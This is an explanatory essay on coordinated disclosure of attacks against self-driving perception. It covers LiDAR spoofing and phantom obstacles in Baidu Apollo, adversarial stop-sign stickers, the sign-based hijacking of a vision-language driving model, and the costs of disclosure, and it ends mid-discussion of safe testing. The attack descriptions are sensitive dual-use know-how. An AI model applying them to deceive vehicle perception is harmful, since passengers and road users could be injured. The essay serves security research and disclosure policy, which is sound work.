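# Responsible disclosure of attacks on self-driving perception

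## What a perception vulnerability is and what disclosing one involves

Self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance steer and brake based on the output of their perception system, the sensors and software that detect road users, obstacles, lanes and signs. Security researchers have shown repeatedly that an outsider can make the system detect an object that is not there, or miss one that is, by changing what the sensors receive. A perception vulnerability is a weakness that allows this.

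Responsible disclosure, which many in the field now call coordinated disclosure, means telling the people who can fix a weakness before publishing it. Security researchers developed the practice for ordinary software, where one company usually wrote the faulty code and can fix it. That is only partly true of perception systems, which is why much of the difficulty in disclosing attacks on them arises.

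### From the sensor to the driving decision

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a structured review by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), divides the work of an automated vehicle into three modules. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Planning locates the vehicle, predicts how others will move and chooses a path. Control issues the steering, acceleration and braking commands. Each module treats the previous module's output as correct, so a perception error can affect planning and control and cause a sudden stop or a collision.

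A camera records a flat image, and a neural network (a machine-learning model trained on examples) returns a list of boxes around objects, each with a label and a confidence score. Cameras are cheap and capture fine detail but perform poorly in low light. LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The distance is the speed of light multiplied by the travel time, divided by two because the pulse goes out and back. Measurements at many angles form a "point cloud", a three-dimensional scatter of points in which another neural network detects objects. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It also measures speed and works in fog and rain, but its resolution is coarser.

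Many vehicles then combine data from their sensors, which engineers call fusion. In early fusion, the software merges the raw or lightly processed data before it looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the software compares the results. One common test projects the LiDAR detector's box onto the camera image and computes its intersection over union with the camera detector's box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the ratio exceeds a set threshold, the software treats the two boxes as one object. Fusion makes deception harder because a false signal in one sensor may have no match in another. But Khan and colleagues point out that attackers can also target the rules for reconciling the sensors, and they found few studies that examine those rules.

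*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) traces how LiDAR data moves through Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. Apollo discards points that lie off the road, divides the area around the vehicle into a grid and summarises the points in each cell. A neural network estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. Apollo then groups the likely cells into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. A tracker links the boxes over time and works out each object's speed and acceleration, a prediction module estimates where each object will go, and the planning module decides whether to stop, yield or change lane.

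Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, observe that later steps such as tracking and prediction sometimes filter an error out and sometimes amplify it. Deceiving one component therefore doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will become dangerous.

### Where deception can enter

An attacker can corrupt a sensor's measurements by spoofing, which means sending the sensor false signals that it accepts as real. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that spoofing works because the attacker uses the same physical channel as the sensor, so a LiDAR receiver can accept light from someone else's laser as a reflection of its own. Someone at the roadside could therefore add points to the LiDAR's point cloud where the road is empty. Every program downstream may then work as designed and still produce a false result.

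The measurement may also be accurate but the model's interpretation wrong. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. If a model M gives an input x its correct label y, the attacker looks for an altered input x′, close to x, for which M(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label y′, so that M(x′) = y′. The standard example is a stop sign with specially designed stickers. The camera records the sign and stickers accurately, but the model labels the sign a speed limit. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe the alterations as imperceptible to human eyes, which is true of many digital examples. On a real road, the camera must be able to detect the change, which limits how faint it can be.

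An attacker may have to fool both the sensor and the neural network. When Cao and colleagues repeated a known LiDAR spoofing method against Apollo, they could inject false points, but the software never reported an obstacle in their trials. They succeeded only after shaping the false points to mislead the neural network as well. Their first method of shaping the points worked about 30% of the time, and a better one worked about 75% of the time. They then used recorded driving data in Apollo's simulator to make a moving vehicle brake for a phantom obstacle and to keep a stopped vehicle waiting after a traffic light turned green. They assumed full knowledge of the model and the perception software, and they did not test either scenario with a vehicle on a road.

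### The stop-sign stickers of 2017 and 2018

The sticker work made the subject famous and started an argument about what exactly had been fooled. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) opened that argument in July with *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, which reported that the printed adversarial images known at the time did not disrupt object detection from a moving platform. This was apparently because each image worked only over a small range of distances, and an approaching car passes through the full range. The group thought the phenomenon might be little more than a curiosity unless someone could build examples that worked from most viewpoints.

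Soon afterwards Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, presented stickers that fooled image classifiers from varying distances and angles. On a real stop sign, the stickers produced the intended wrong label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers had built the two classifiers themselves, and they cropped each image to the sign before classifying it. *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017), a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, reported that researchers could confuse "the road sign detection algorithms of self-driving cars", although the experiment had tested neither a self-driving car's software nor a detection algorithm.

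By October the sceptics' main point was the distinction between classifiers and detectors. A classifier gives an image one label, while a detector first has to find the regions worth labelling. The detector's boxes rarely fit an object exactly, so an adversarial pattern must still work despite shifts and changes of scale that tight cropping removes. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from the sticker study. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The group said it was not claiming that detectors were immune.

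In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry themselves fooled the same two detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, although they needed large alterations. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) then extended the sticker method from classifiers to a detector, YOLO v2, which failed to detect the altered objects in indoor and outdoor tests. The 2018 paper left open whether the effect would carry over to moving vehicles or to real autonomous ones.

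Within about a year, the field went from "no need to worry" to working attacks on standard detectors. Each result was sound for the model the researchers tested, and the mistakes came from applying it to other systems. Production cars add further complications. For example, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that sign-recognition software in commercial systems commonly keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it.

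### Who is driving when the detection is false

The same false detection can have different consequences in different vehicles. The engineering standard SAE J3016 ranks automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). But for disclosure, the important distinction is between driver assistance, which a human driver must supervise at all times, and automated driving, which works without human supervision under stated conditions, as in a robotaxi.

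Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an attack on lane centring, a Level 2 driver-assistance function. A deceptive patch on the road surface shifted the detected lane to the left, and the vehicle steered left. An attentive driver might correct that in time. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so its passengers depend on whatever cross-checks its systems perform. A driver faced with the phantom obstacle at the traffic light can press the accelerator, but an empty robotaxi may block the junction until its operator steps in. Supervision probably helps least against sudden braking, because a car behind may hit before the driver understands what is happening.

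Even specialists confuse driver assistance with autonomous driving. Gupta and Passerone describe a fatal crash in Florida as involving a "Tesla autonomous vehicle operating in Autopilot mode", although Autopilot is driver assistance. A disclosure with the same error misinforms the public about whether the evidence of risk concerns cars with a supervising driver or cars without one.

### How it differs from an ordinary software bug

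Security practitioners define vulnerabilities broadly. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses the definition from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and affected companies. Under this definition, a vulnerability is any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, whether the cause is a code defect, a design decision or an unexpected interaction between systems. Perception weaknesses meet this definition, although they fit it awkwardly.

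An attack on perception can work without access to the vehicle's computer, which an attacker usually needs, over a network or by hand, to exploit an ordinary bug. Eykholt and colleagues assumed an attacker who could alter objects along the road but had no control over the vehicle's systems. LiDAR spoofing requires no contact with the sensor and no interference with the data it sends. Passwords, firewalls and encrypted connections don't protect against a misleading sign. The attacker may still need to know a good deal about the model, as Cao and colleagues assumed, which is easier to learn when the software is open source.

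The weakness may also affect many makers' products at once. A CERT/CC vulnerability note says that every classifier trained by gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors) is open to adversarial examples. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, also from CERT/CC, asks whom a coordinator should contact about that. The researchers who described the method have deployed nothing, and outsiders often cannot tell which products contain a model trained this way. For LiDAR, *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, notes that sensor-level weaknesses can generalise across perception architectures. The sticker dispute is a reason for some caution, because a weakness can be common to a whole class of models while a particular attack works on only a few of them. A finder who has tested an attack on one model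 therefore cannot assume it works on the others.

Then there is the question of what to correct. When a program has a conventional bug, the company can name the affected versions, change the faulty lines and send out a patch. Spring and colleagues place adversarial examples at the level of the algorithm, which they distinguish from errors in one product's implementation. A trained model's behaviour comes from its training data and a very large number of numerical settings, and no single line of code produces the wrong label. The maker can retrain the model or add checks around it, with no assurance that a new adversarial example won't defeat the result. (For the same reason these weaknesses fit poorly into the system of CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for known vulnerabilities.)

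A software update may not be enough to fix a weakness in the sensor. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, reports that newer units vary the timing of their pulses and mark them so that the receiver can recognise its own, while first-generation units do neither. The owner of an older unit may have to replace it to get these protections. CERT/CC's guide says of embedded devices in general that neither firmware upgrades nor physical replacement can be expected quickly, if at all. New hardware is not a complete solution either, since *Navigating Threats* also reports an attack that makes real objects disappear from the output of the newer LiDARs.

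Security engineers distinguish fixes, which remove a weakness, from mitigations, which leave it in place but make it harder to exploit or less harmful. Spring and colleagues count retiring the vulnerable system as a fix. Most proposed defences for perception are mitigations, such as comparing sensors with one another, checking that an object persists over time, and discarding LiDAR points that are probably reflections from the ground. These can be well worth having, but a company that calls one of them a fix is overstating what it has done.

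### Non-disclosure, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

A person who finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* sets out the main positions.

- **Non-disclosure** keeps all information private, sometimes under a legal agreement. It protects a company's secrets and leaves its customers unaware of the danger.
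- **Full disclosure** publishes everything at once, including any working demonstration of the attack, without waiting for a fix. The company typically has less than a day's warning, or none. Defenders of this course argue that customers can then judge the products they own and press the maker to act.
- **Coordinated disclosure** begins with a private report to the company. Finder and company agree on a date, sometimes through a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and publish together when it arrives. The interval between report and publication is the notice period. If they cannot agree, the case may end in full disclosure after all.

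How much detail to publish is partly a separate choice. Coordinated disclosure usually ends in what CERT/CC calls limited disclosure, which leaves out the working demonstration or other technical details so that companies have time to develop and distribute a fix. The parties can also agree to publish everything.

CERT/CC has coordinated reports since it was founded in 1988, but for a long time the field had no agreed procedure. Christey and Wysopal (2002), in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, called disclosure "a divisive topic for years" and tried to settle it with a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. By "responsible" they meant a formal, repeatable process, which ran from the introduction of the flaw through discovery, notification, validation, resolution and release to follow-up. Finders should check that a flaw was real and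 repeatable before reporting it, and companies had to make reporting easy, even for people who were not their customers. Christey (2002), in *it's all about timing*, a message to a security mailing list, credited much of the draft to an earlier document called RFPolicy, which had concentrated on the researcher's side. The draft expired in October 2002, eight months after it was submitted, but the word "responsible" stayed in use.

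The word "responsible" implied that anyone who published without waiting was irresponsible. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) proposed "coordinated" instead, arguing that the constant dispute between supporters of responsible and full disclosure was getting in the way of protecting customers. Microsoft conceded that little else had changed, and Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges* (2010) quoted the head of the company's security response team as saying, "This isn't a drastic departure at all".

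CERT/CC distinguishes "responsible" disclosure, in which the finder announces a deadline and expects the company to keep to it, from coordinated disclosure, in which the two negotiate. It also considers the older term "responsible" too vague, because informing a company may not help the people who use its product, and the aim should be to get them a fix. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) collects the centre's experience, and CERT/CC still revises it online.

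The online edition reports that most companies and researchers working on conventional computers now have a workable habit of allowing some time for repairs before publication. It expresses much less confidence about newer kinds of product. According to the guide, CERT/CC caused controversy in 2004 by advising people to use a different web browser while the most popular one had a known flaw. The guide gives "drive a different car" as the equivalent advice for vehicles.

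## Deciding whether to look for attacks before anyone uses them

Researchers who look for attacks on perception systems have to build some, and they need a good reason to build something that could hurt people. Yulong Cao and Z. Morley Mao of the University of Michigan published a study of LiDAR spoofing with their colleagues in 2019. They explained their reasons the next year in an article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public. They hoped that exploiting the weaknesses themselves would "trigger an alarm for teams building autonomous technologies". They also hoped to uncover further problems before "bad actors" could exploit them on the road.

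The argument depends on several premises that Cao and Mao left mostly unstated:

1. The weakness exists whether or not anyone looks for it.
2. Someone with worse intentions could find it.
3. Engineers would otherwise miss it, or would know about it and give it a low priority.
4. Repair costs less before the vehicles are in wide use.

If all of these conditions hold, an early search gives engineers time they would not otherwise have. The argument also depends on engineers acting on the warning, and nobody can judge whether they will until after disclosure.

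### What the LiDAR study showed

Cao and colleagues worked with version 3.0 of Baidu Apollo, which they said had more than 100 partners and mass-production agreements with several companies, including Volvo and Ford. They tested their attack on 300 frames from a 30-second LiDAR recording of local roads in Sunnyvale, California, which also came from Baidu.

Their best-known result, a success rate of about 75%, is for the largest number of false points they could inject reliably in the laboratory. When they averaged over weaker versions of the attack as well, the rate was 43.3%. Apollo classified every successful phantom as a vehicle, although the group had not aimed for that.

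In the simulated braking scenario, the car went from 43 km/h to a standstill within one second. In the traffic light scenario, the group concluded that an attacker could hold the car in place after the light turned green by continuing the false signal. Apollo has rules for overtaking and for driving round a stationary obstacle, but neither applied, and the software produced a stop decision both times.

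The simulator replays sensor data and shows what the software decides. It has no physics engine, so the simulated car does exactly what the software plans. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second means decelerating at about 12 metres per second squared, or 1.2 times gravity, which few road cars can do. The result is therefore good evidence that Apollo would order an emergency stop, but poor evidence of how a real car would move. The group acknowledged that their results could not directly demonstrate the attack's performance or practicality in the real world, where an attacker would have to hit the sensor of a moving car.

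The article for The Conversation mentioned the recorded data but not the simulator or this limitation, and it warned that a deceived vehicle could cause a crash. Perception engineers can read the paper and account for what the article left out, but the executives who set their budgets are more likely to have read the article.

### Whether the weakness is there before anyone looks

A LiDAR receiver that mistakes another laser's light for its own reflection has that weakness from the day it leaves the factory, whether or not anyone looks for it. Two groups have demonstrated the weakness. Petit and colleagues made false points appear in a LiDAR's output. Shin (2017), at KAIST in South Korea, extended the method and also showed that an attacker could stop a LiDAR from sensing anything in a chosen direction.

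The phantom obstacle is a harder case, because Apollo reported an obstacle only when the false points formed a specially designed pattern. The software was already susceptible to such patterns, but the patterns did not exist until researchers calculated them. People who favour searching tend to say that researchers "found" the attack, while critics tend to say they "created" it, and both are partly right.

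The study also found something closer to an ordinary design flaw. When Apollo summarises the LiDAR points in each cell of its grid, it loses information about their height. Real reflections from the road surface could therefore merge with the false points and help form a phantom obstacle. In one example, most of the phantom's points were real reflections from the ground. The flaw was in Apollo before the group studied it, and the group could suggest fixing it by filtering out the ground reflections or keeping more of the height information.

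### Whether someone else would find it

Finding and announcing a weakness helps attackers if nobody else would ever have found it. Rescorla quantified this concern for ordinary software in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004).

He compared two ways a vulnerability can come to light. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds it and tells the maker, and the announcement appears together with a fix. Attackers learn of the weakness from the announcement and attack machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix. These intrusions cost C_pub. In the second, attackers find the vulnerability first and exploit it privately, at a cost of C_priv, until someone notices and the maker issues a fix. The public phase then follows, so the total cost is C_priv + C_pub.

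Now suppose that a researcher finds the vulnerability and tells nobody. The cost is zero unless someone else finds it, which happens with probability p. Rescorla assumed that any such person would be an attacker, an assumption that favours disclosure. Disclosure then reduces the expected cost only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If private exploitation does a quarter as much harm as public exploitation, for example, p has to exceed 80%. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who has not started looking, since not looking has the same effect on attackers as finding an attack and not disclosing it.

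Rescorla expected p to be low. If searching steadily used up a program's vulnerabilities, the rate of discovery should fall over time, but his data could not rule out a constant rate. A constant rate would suggest that many vulnerabilities remained, which would make two people unlikely to find the same one. He admitted that the data were poor. In a June 2004 mailing-list message, he agreed that how often people independently find the same bugs was an open question. He was replying to a critic whose experience suggested that it happens often.

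Later studies tried to measure how often different people find the same vulnerability. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) examined Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. Of 182 vulnerabilities for which Microsoft credited an outside finder, 14 (7.69%) were reported independently by at least two people while the company was still working on the patch. That is probably an undercount, because patches usually took less than three months, which left little time for a second report, and Microsoft may not have credited every finder. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found a rediscovery rate of 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android.

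Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied a private collection of exploits for vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, put RAND's rediscovery rate at 5.7% a year and warned that the rate depends heavily on the interval measured. Over the collection's full 14 years it reached 40%, according to The Intercept (2017). The Intercept also quoted an objection from Healey, of Columbia University, that RAND could count a rediscovery only if someone had made it public. The figures leave out the rediscoveries that governments and criminals keep secret, which matter most here.

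Ozment concluded that rediscovery was too common to ignore and that hunting for vulnerabilities might well benefit society. The first conclusion is sound. The second needs more than these numbers. With p at 12.7%, Rescorla's inequality holds only if private exploitation costs almost seven times as much as public exploitation. With p at 40%, private exploitation still has to cost one and a half times as much. The true lifetime rates may be higher than any of these studies could detect, and searching may have benefits that the formula omits, such as teaching engineers to avoid a whole type of mistake. (Rescorla mentioned the argument that embarrassment pushes companies to write safer software, and found no good data for it.)

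For software, the rates have probably risen since. In *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026), longtime Linux maintainer Willy Tarreau said that the Linux kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. The list was now getting duplicate reports from different people every day, which he said had never happened before. The cause was AI tools that search for bugs. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quoted new Linux documentation saying that several researchers find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that Torvalds, who created Linux, considers these bugs "pretty much by definition not secret".

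It is unclear how far these counts apply to perception, because they cover separate bugs in code, while a perception vulnerability may be common to a whole class of sensors or models. The history of LiDAR spoofing doesn't settle the question either. Several groups produced successive attacks within a few years, so other people clearly had the skill and the interest. But each group had read the previous group's work, so these were not independent rediscoveries, and a critic could fairly say that publication sped up the sequence.

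According to Ozment, people tend to find the same weaknesses when they use similar tools, when the critical part of a product is small, or when a new kind of weakness or target attracts many searchers at once. LiDAR perception met most of these conditions in 2019. Adversarial examples were a popular research topic, Apollo's code was open to anyone, and the study named LiDAR-based perception as an unexplored target. Someone else would probably have tried adversarial examples on LiDAR perception within a few years, although nobody can put a percentage on it.

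### Whether engineers would have found it themselves

The best evidence that engineers needed help comes from the Michigan group's first test on Apollo, in which the published spoofing method failed. A Baidu engineer who got the same result could reasonably have stopped there. The group kept going and found that an attacker who took the neural network into account could get past this apparent protection.

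Engineers also had good reason to think that sensor fusion would expose false LiDAR points, because earlier research had shown that checking them against a camera often did. Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) describes a study by Spencer Hallyburton, Miroslav Pajic, Cao, Mao and others in which false points passed this check and shifted the apparent position of a nearby car by several metres. Hallyburton added that nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding whether data from the LiDAR and a pair of cameras agree, or what the vehicle should do if they don't.

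Road testing would be unlikely to expose either weakness, however many miles a company drove, because ordinary traffic doesn't produce signals designed to deceive the software. Finding these weaknesses takes someone who is trying to cause the failure. Companies can employ such people, and some of their work never becomes public. Baidu's engineers may have known about the problem before 2019.

They may also have known about it and had good reasons to rank it low. 4brad's *Tricking LIDARS and robocars*, a commentary on Petit's work, called the attack real but not "a particularly frightening one", since a well-designed car would at worst brake for an obstacle that wasn't there. A team with a long list of hazards has to weigh such an attack against failures that happen every week without any attacker. To rank a weakness, the team needs to know how bad the outcome would be and how likely someone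 is to try it. The 2019 study offered evidence about the severity but almost none about the likelihood.

### Whether it is still early

Early repair is usually cheaper for hardware, because replacing a sensor costs money for every vehicle. Rescorla assumed that the cost of fixing software is also very roughly proportional to the number of machines, because each owner had to install the patch. But a robotaxi operator manages the whole fleet and can send the same software to every car, so the number of cars affects the cost much less.

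Robotaxis were already carrying passengers when Cao and Mao wrote. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, a 2020 follow-up to their study, mentioned robotaxi services run by Waymo and Baidu and self-driving trucks used by UPS. Robotaxis are much more common now. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) added that the company hoped to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reported that Waymo was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas.

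With four thousand driverless cars on public streets, the technology is no longer experimental. But if Waymo meets its target, at least four-fifths of its fleet at the end of 2027 will be cars that were not in service in October 2026, so a weakness reported in time could still change the design of most of the fleet. The figures cover only one operator, and such plans often slip.

Each new generation of sensors also starts a new early period. SlashGear's *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?* reports that Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, down from 29 in the fifth, and a redesigned LiDAR. An attack on the older sensors may not work on the newer ones, so searching too early can produce findings about equipment that no longer matters. The most useful time to look is probably when a design is nearly final and production has barely begun, but outside researchers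 seldom get access to the equipment at that stage.

The argument applies to new types of driving model much as it did in 2020. Some developers are experimenting with vision-language models, which process images and text together. Alvaro Cardenas's team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, deceived one such model in tests using simulations and a miniature car. In The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, Cardenas said that researchers should anticipate misuse and "design defenses before those weaknesses are exploited". Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, thought the attack was not necessarily a danger to existing vehicles yet. If manufacturers go on to use models of this type, the warning will have come at close to the ideal time.

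It is hard to say the same of cars with driver assistance, because motorists already own many of them, of various ages and makes, and no single operator can call them in for new sensors.

### What people have done to robotaxis on public roads

People deliberately interfere with robotaxis, and the methods known by late 2026 were simple. In Denver, police linked one man to at least 30 attacks on Waymo vehicles after the service opened there in September 2026. He stopped his own car in front of them, put traffic cones around them and threw eggs, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, which cites the New York Times. Waymo had to take the cars out of service for cleaning, which cost about $2,000. The district attorney's office said it did not believe a crime had occurred, because there was no damage. In December, however, Stumpf wrote in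 *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still looking into it.

Some incidents have been more frightening for the people inside. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man in San Francisco who punched a Waymo's windows for six minutes with three passengers inside. The car did not move while he stood close to it. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay put, and the car drove away only when the attacker had moved far enough away. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded a car and tried to open its doors. Elsewhere people have thrown rocks at Waymos, tried to run them off the road or set them on fire.

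In the cone and pedestrian cases the perception system appears to have worked correctly. There really was a cone, or a man, in front of the car. The attackers took advantage of the vehicle's rule that it must not drive into things, and a better detector would only have made the car more certain that it should stay where it was. The remedy, if there is one, lies in the planning software, in remote assistance, or with the police. Technical deception is different because the perception system reports something false. (Eggs could in principle cross the line by covering a sensor, but the accounts from Denver describe dirty cars and not false detections.)

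No confirmed case of technical deception against a robotaxi on a public road seems to have reached the news by late 2026. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but its strength depends on how likely an attack is to become known. If n attacks take place and each independently has a probability d of reaching the news, the chance that none does is (1 − d)ⁿ. With d at 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, ten attacks would all go unreported about 60% of the time, and a hundred would do so less than 1% of the time. The lack of reports is therefore strong evidence against a large number of attacks but only weak evidence against a few.

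There are reasons to think d is low. The laser pulses in LiDAR spoofing are invisible to people, and a passenger whose car braked for nothing would probably blame a software fault. Operators also do not publicise everything they know. Waymo authorised its investigators to report only seven of the Denver incidents to the police, and those seven involved eggs and a man the cars had filmed.

However, the cars record their surroundings continuously, so an operator that suspected a false detection could compare the LiDAR data with the camera images afterwards. A serious crash would also bring in outside investigators. SlashGear cites Waymo's claim that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human benchmarks over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per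 mile over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. These figures make it unlikely that attacks regularly injure people, but they don't rule out isolated attacks or show what people might try when there are five times as many cars.

### Why would anyone bother with a laser?

The Denver incidents suggest an objection to looking for such attacks, which is that attackers have easier methods. The man with the cones kept a robotaxi from moving, roughly what the second simulated attack did, and he needed no knowledge of neural networks. When Duke announced the 2022 study, Pajic himself said there was not much risk that somebody would take the time to set up lasers to trick individual cars passing on the highway.

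Security researchers have a slogan, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", which is the title of a paper by Apruzzese and colleagues. A gradient shows how to alter an input to push a model towards a wrong answer, and many academic attacks depend on it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group, drawn from industry and academia, could not identify an attacker who crafts real attacks this way. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the group for a narrower claim, that there is no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade software that watches a network for intruders.

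Part of this objection applies to cars, because attackers generally choose the easiest method that works and rarely have access to the inside of a company's model. But network software is a special case, since outsiders usually cannot test inputs on it and have simple alternatives that require no knowledge of the model. The objection applies better to the 2019 study, which assumed full access to Apollo, than to the 2020 follow-up, whose attack needed no knowledge of the model. Attacks can become easier within a year of first publication, and anyone who judges that nobody would bother has to allow for that.

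Pajic also named two exceptions. In a military setting, a single vehicle can be valuable enough to justify the effort, which may partly explain why the US Navy and Air Force research offices helped fund the Duke study. And if someone could create the false data points without a physical laser, a single attack might reach many cars at once. Concern about large-scale attacks has since reached the sensor industry. Cadena 3's *Un laboratorio del gobierno de EE.UU. investiga el lidar chino* reports that the US government's Idaho National Laboratory has examined whether Chinese-made LiDARs pose a security risk. The head of Innoviz, an Israeli LiDAR maker, told the outlet that mass disabling of the sensors was one of the dangers. His company competes with the Chinese makers, and according to the article, it is unclear how anyone could disable so many LiDARs at once. Such an attack would work through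 the supply chain rather than a roadside laser.

These considerations suggest which attacks are worth looking for, though they don't make roadside deception a likely crime. An attack that could spread across a fleet or cause a violent manoeuvre at speed deserves attention before anyone has tried it, ahead of one that affects a single car in one place and has no more effect than putting a traffic cone in the road.

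### Whether the search itself does harm

Rescorla's objection remains that searching produces knowledge attackers would not otherwise have had, but this is hard to reconcile with the view that attackers have simpler means. If hardly anyone would use a laser even with instructions, C_pub and C_priv are both close to zero, and publication does little damage. If many people would use one, publication could do serious damage, but leaving the weakness for them to find is also a serious danger. A critic who uses both arguments has to identify attackers who would never work out the method themselves but would take the trouble to use it once someone else had. Such people may exist, and much then depends on whether published details help them, which is a separate question from whether to look for attacks.

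Rescorla's model also assumes that a fix arrives with the announcement. This is not true of many perception vulnerabilities, because the remedy is a partial mitigation or a new sensor. The period of public exposure is then longer than in his model, so C_pub is larger. This weakens the case for looking for attacks where nobody could act on the result, and strengthens the case for looking for them in designs that a company can still change.

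In the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked whether the field needed its own procedures for confidentially reporting vulnerabilities in AI systems, including adversarial inputs. They also urged researchers to let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on. Reporting procedures apply once someone has found a weakness, whereas the advice about priorities applies earlier, when a group is still choosing its project. A group that follows this advice may sometimes decide not to develop an attack it could have built.

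Time spent on attacks is also time taken from other work, which Rescorla counted as a substantial drawback of vulnerability hunting. Some people also complain that academia rewards attacks more than defences, because deceiving a car makes a more striking demonstration than a defence that works. This is plausible, but they usually don't give the figures that would test it, such as acceptance rates and citations for each kind of paper.

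The LiDAR papers only partly support this. The 2019 study is mostly about the attack and proposes defences at the end. The 2020 follow-up presented a stronger attack together with a defence called CARLO, which checks whether a detected object blocks the sensor's view of what is behind it, as a real object would. CARLO was designed to work with existing detection models unmodified, so an engineering team that received both the attack and the defence could have tried the defence the same week.

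## Testing an attack safely and lawfully

Where a group tests an attack determines who could get hurt if it works. In rough order of increasing risk, the settings are recorded data, simulation, a scale model, a stationary vehicle, a closed road and a public road. Each step usually brings the test closer to real driving and puts more people at risk if something goes wrong. A careful group therefore starts with the safest setting in which it can answer its question and moves on only when it can learn nothing more there.

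### Tests without a moving car

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) began with recorded data in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*. Online map construction uses a car's cameras to map road edges, lane dividers and crossings as it drives, instead of relying on a stored map. The group found that models tend to draw the two sides of a road as mirror images. At a fork, a model may draw a straight edge where the road turns off, and interference from the roadside makes that mistake more likely.

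Researchers added simulated interference to 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and gave the resulting maps to a route planner. The attack raised the share of scenes in which the planner failed to reach at least one of its goals from 27% to 44%. A second version raised the share of scenes with a planned path across the real edge of the road from 10% to 27%.

Testing an attack on recorded images endangers nobody, because no car moves, and other researchers can repeat the test exactly. It can show that a model makes a certain error on certain images, and how often. But the researchers have edited the attack into the images, and a real camera might record it differently. The car in the recording also follows its original path whatever the software decides.

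If a simulator models the vehicle's motion, the software's decisions can change what happens next. The simulator that Cao and colleagues used for their phantom obstacle did not model this motion. A simulator can also repeat a crash many times without hurting anyone. Its sensors are models too, so the accuracy of the result depends on how well it simulates light, weather and the road surface.

Testing on a scale model adds real cameras and real light. Alvaro Cardenas's team used a miniature car. A 2 kg model moving at 2 metres per second has a kinetic energy of 4 joules, compared with about 52,000 joules for a 1,500 kg car at 30 km/h, so a collision with the model would at worst bruise someone's ankle. Such a test can show that an attack developed on a computer also works in the physical world. The results are weaker evidence about a full-sized car, which has higher cameras and usually runs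 different software.

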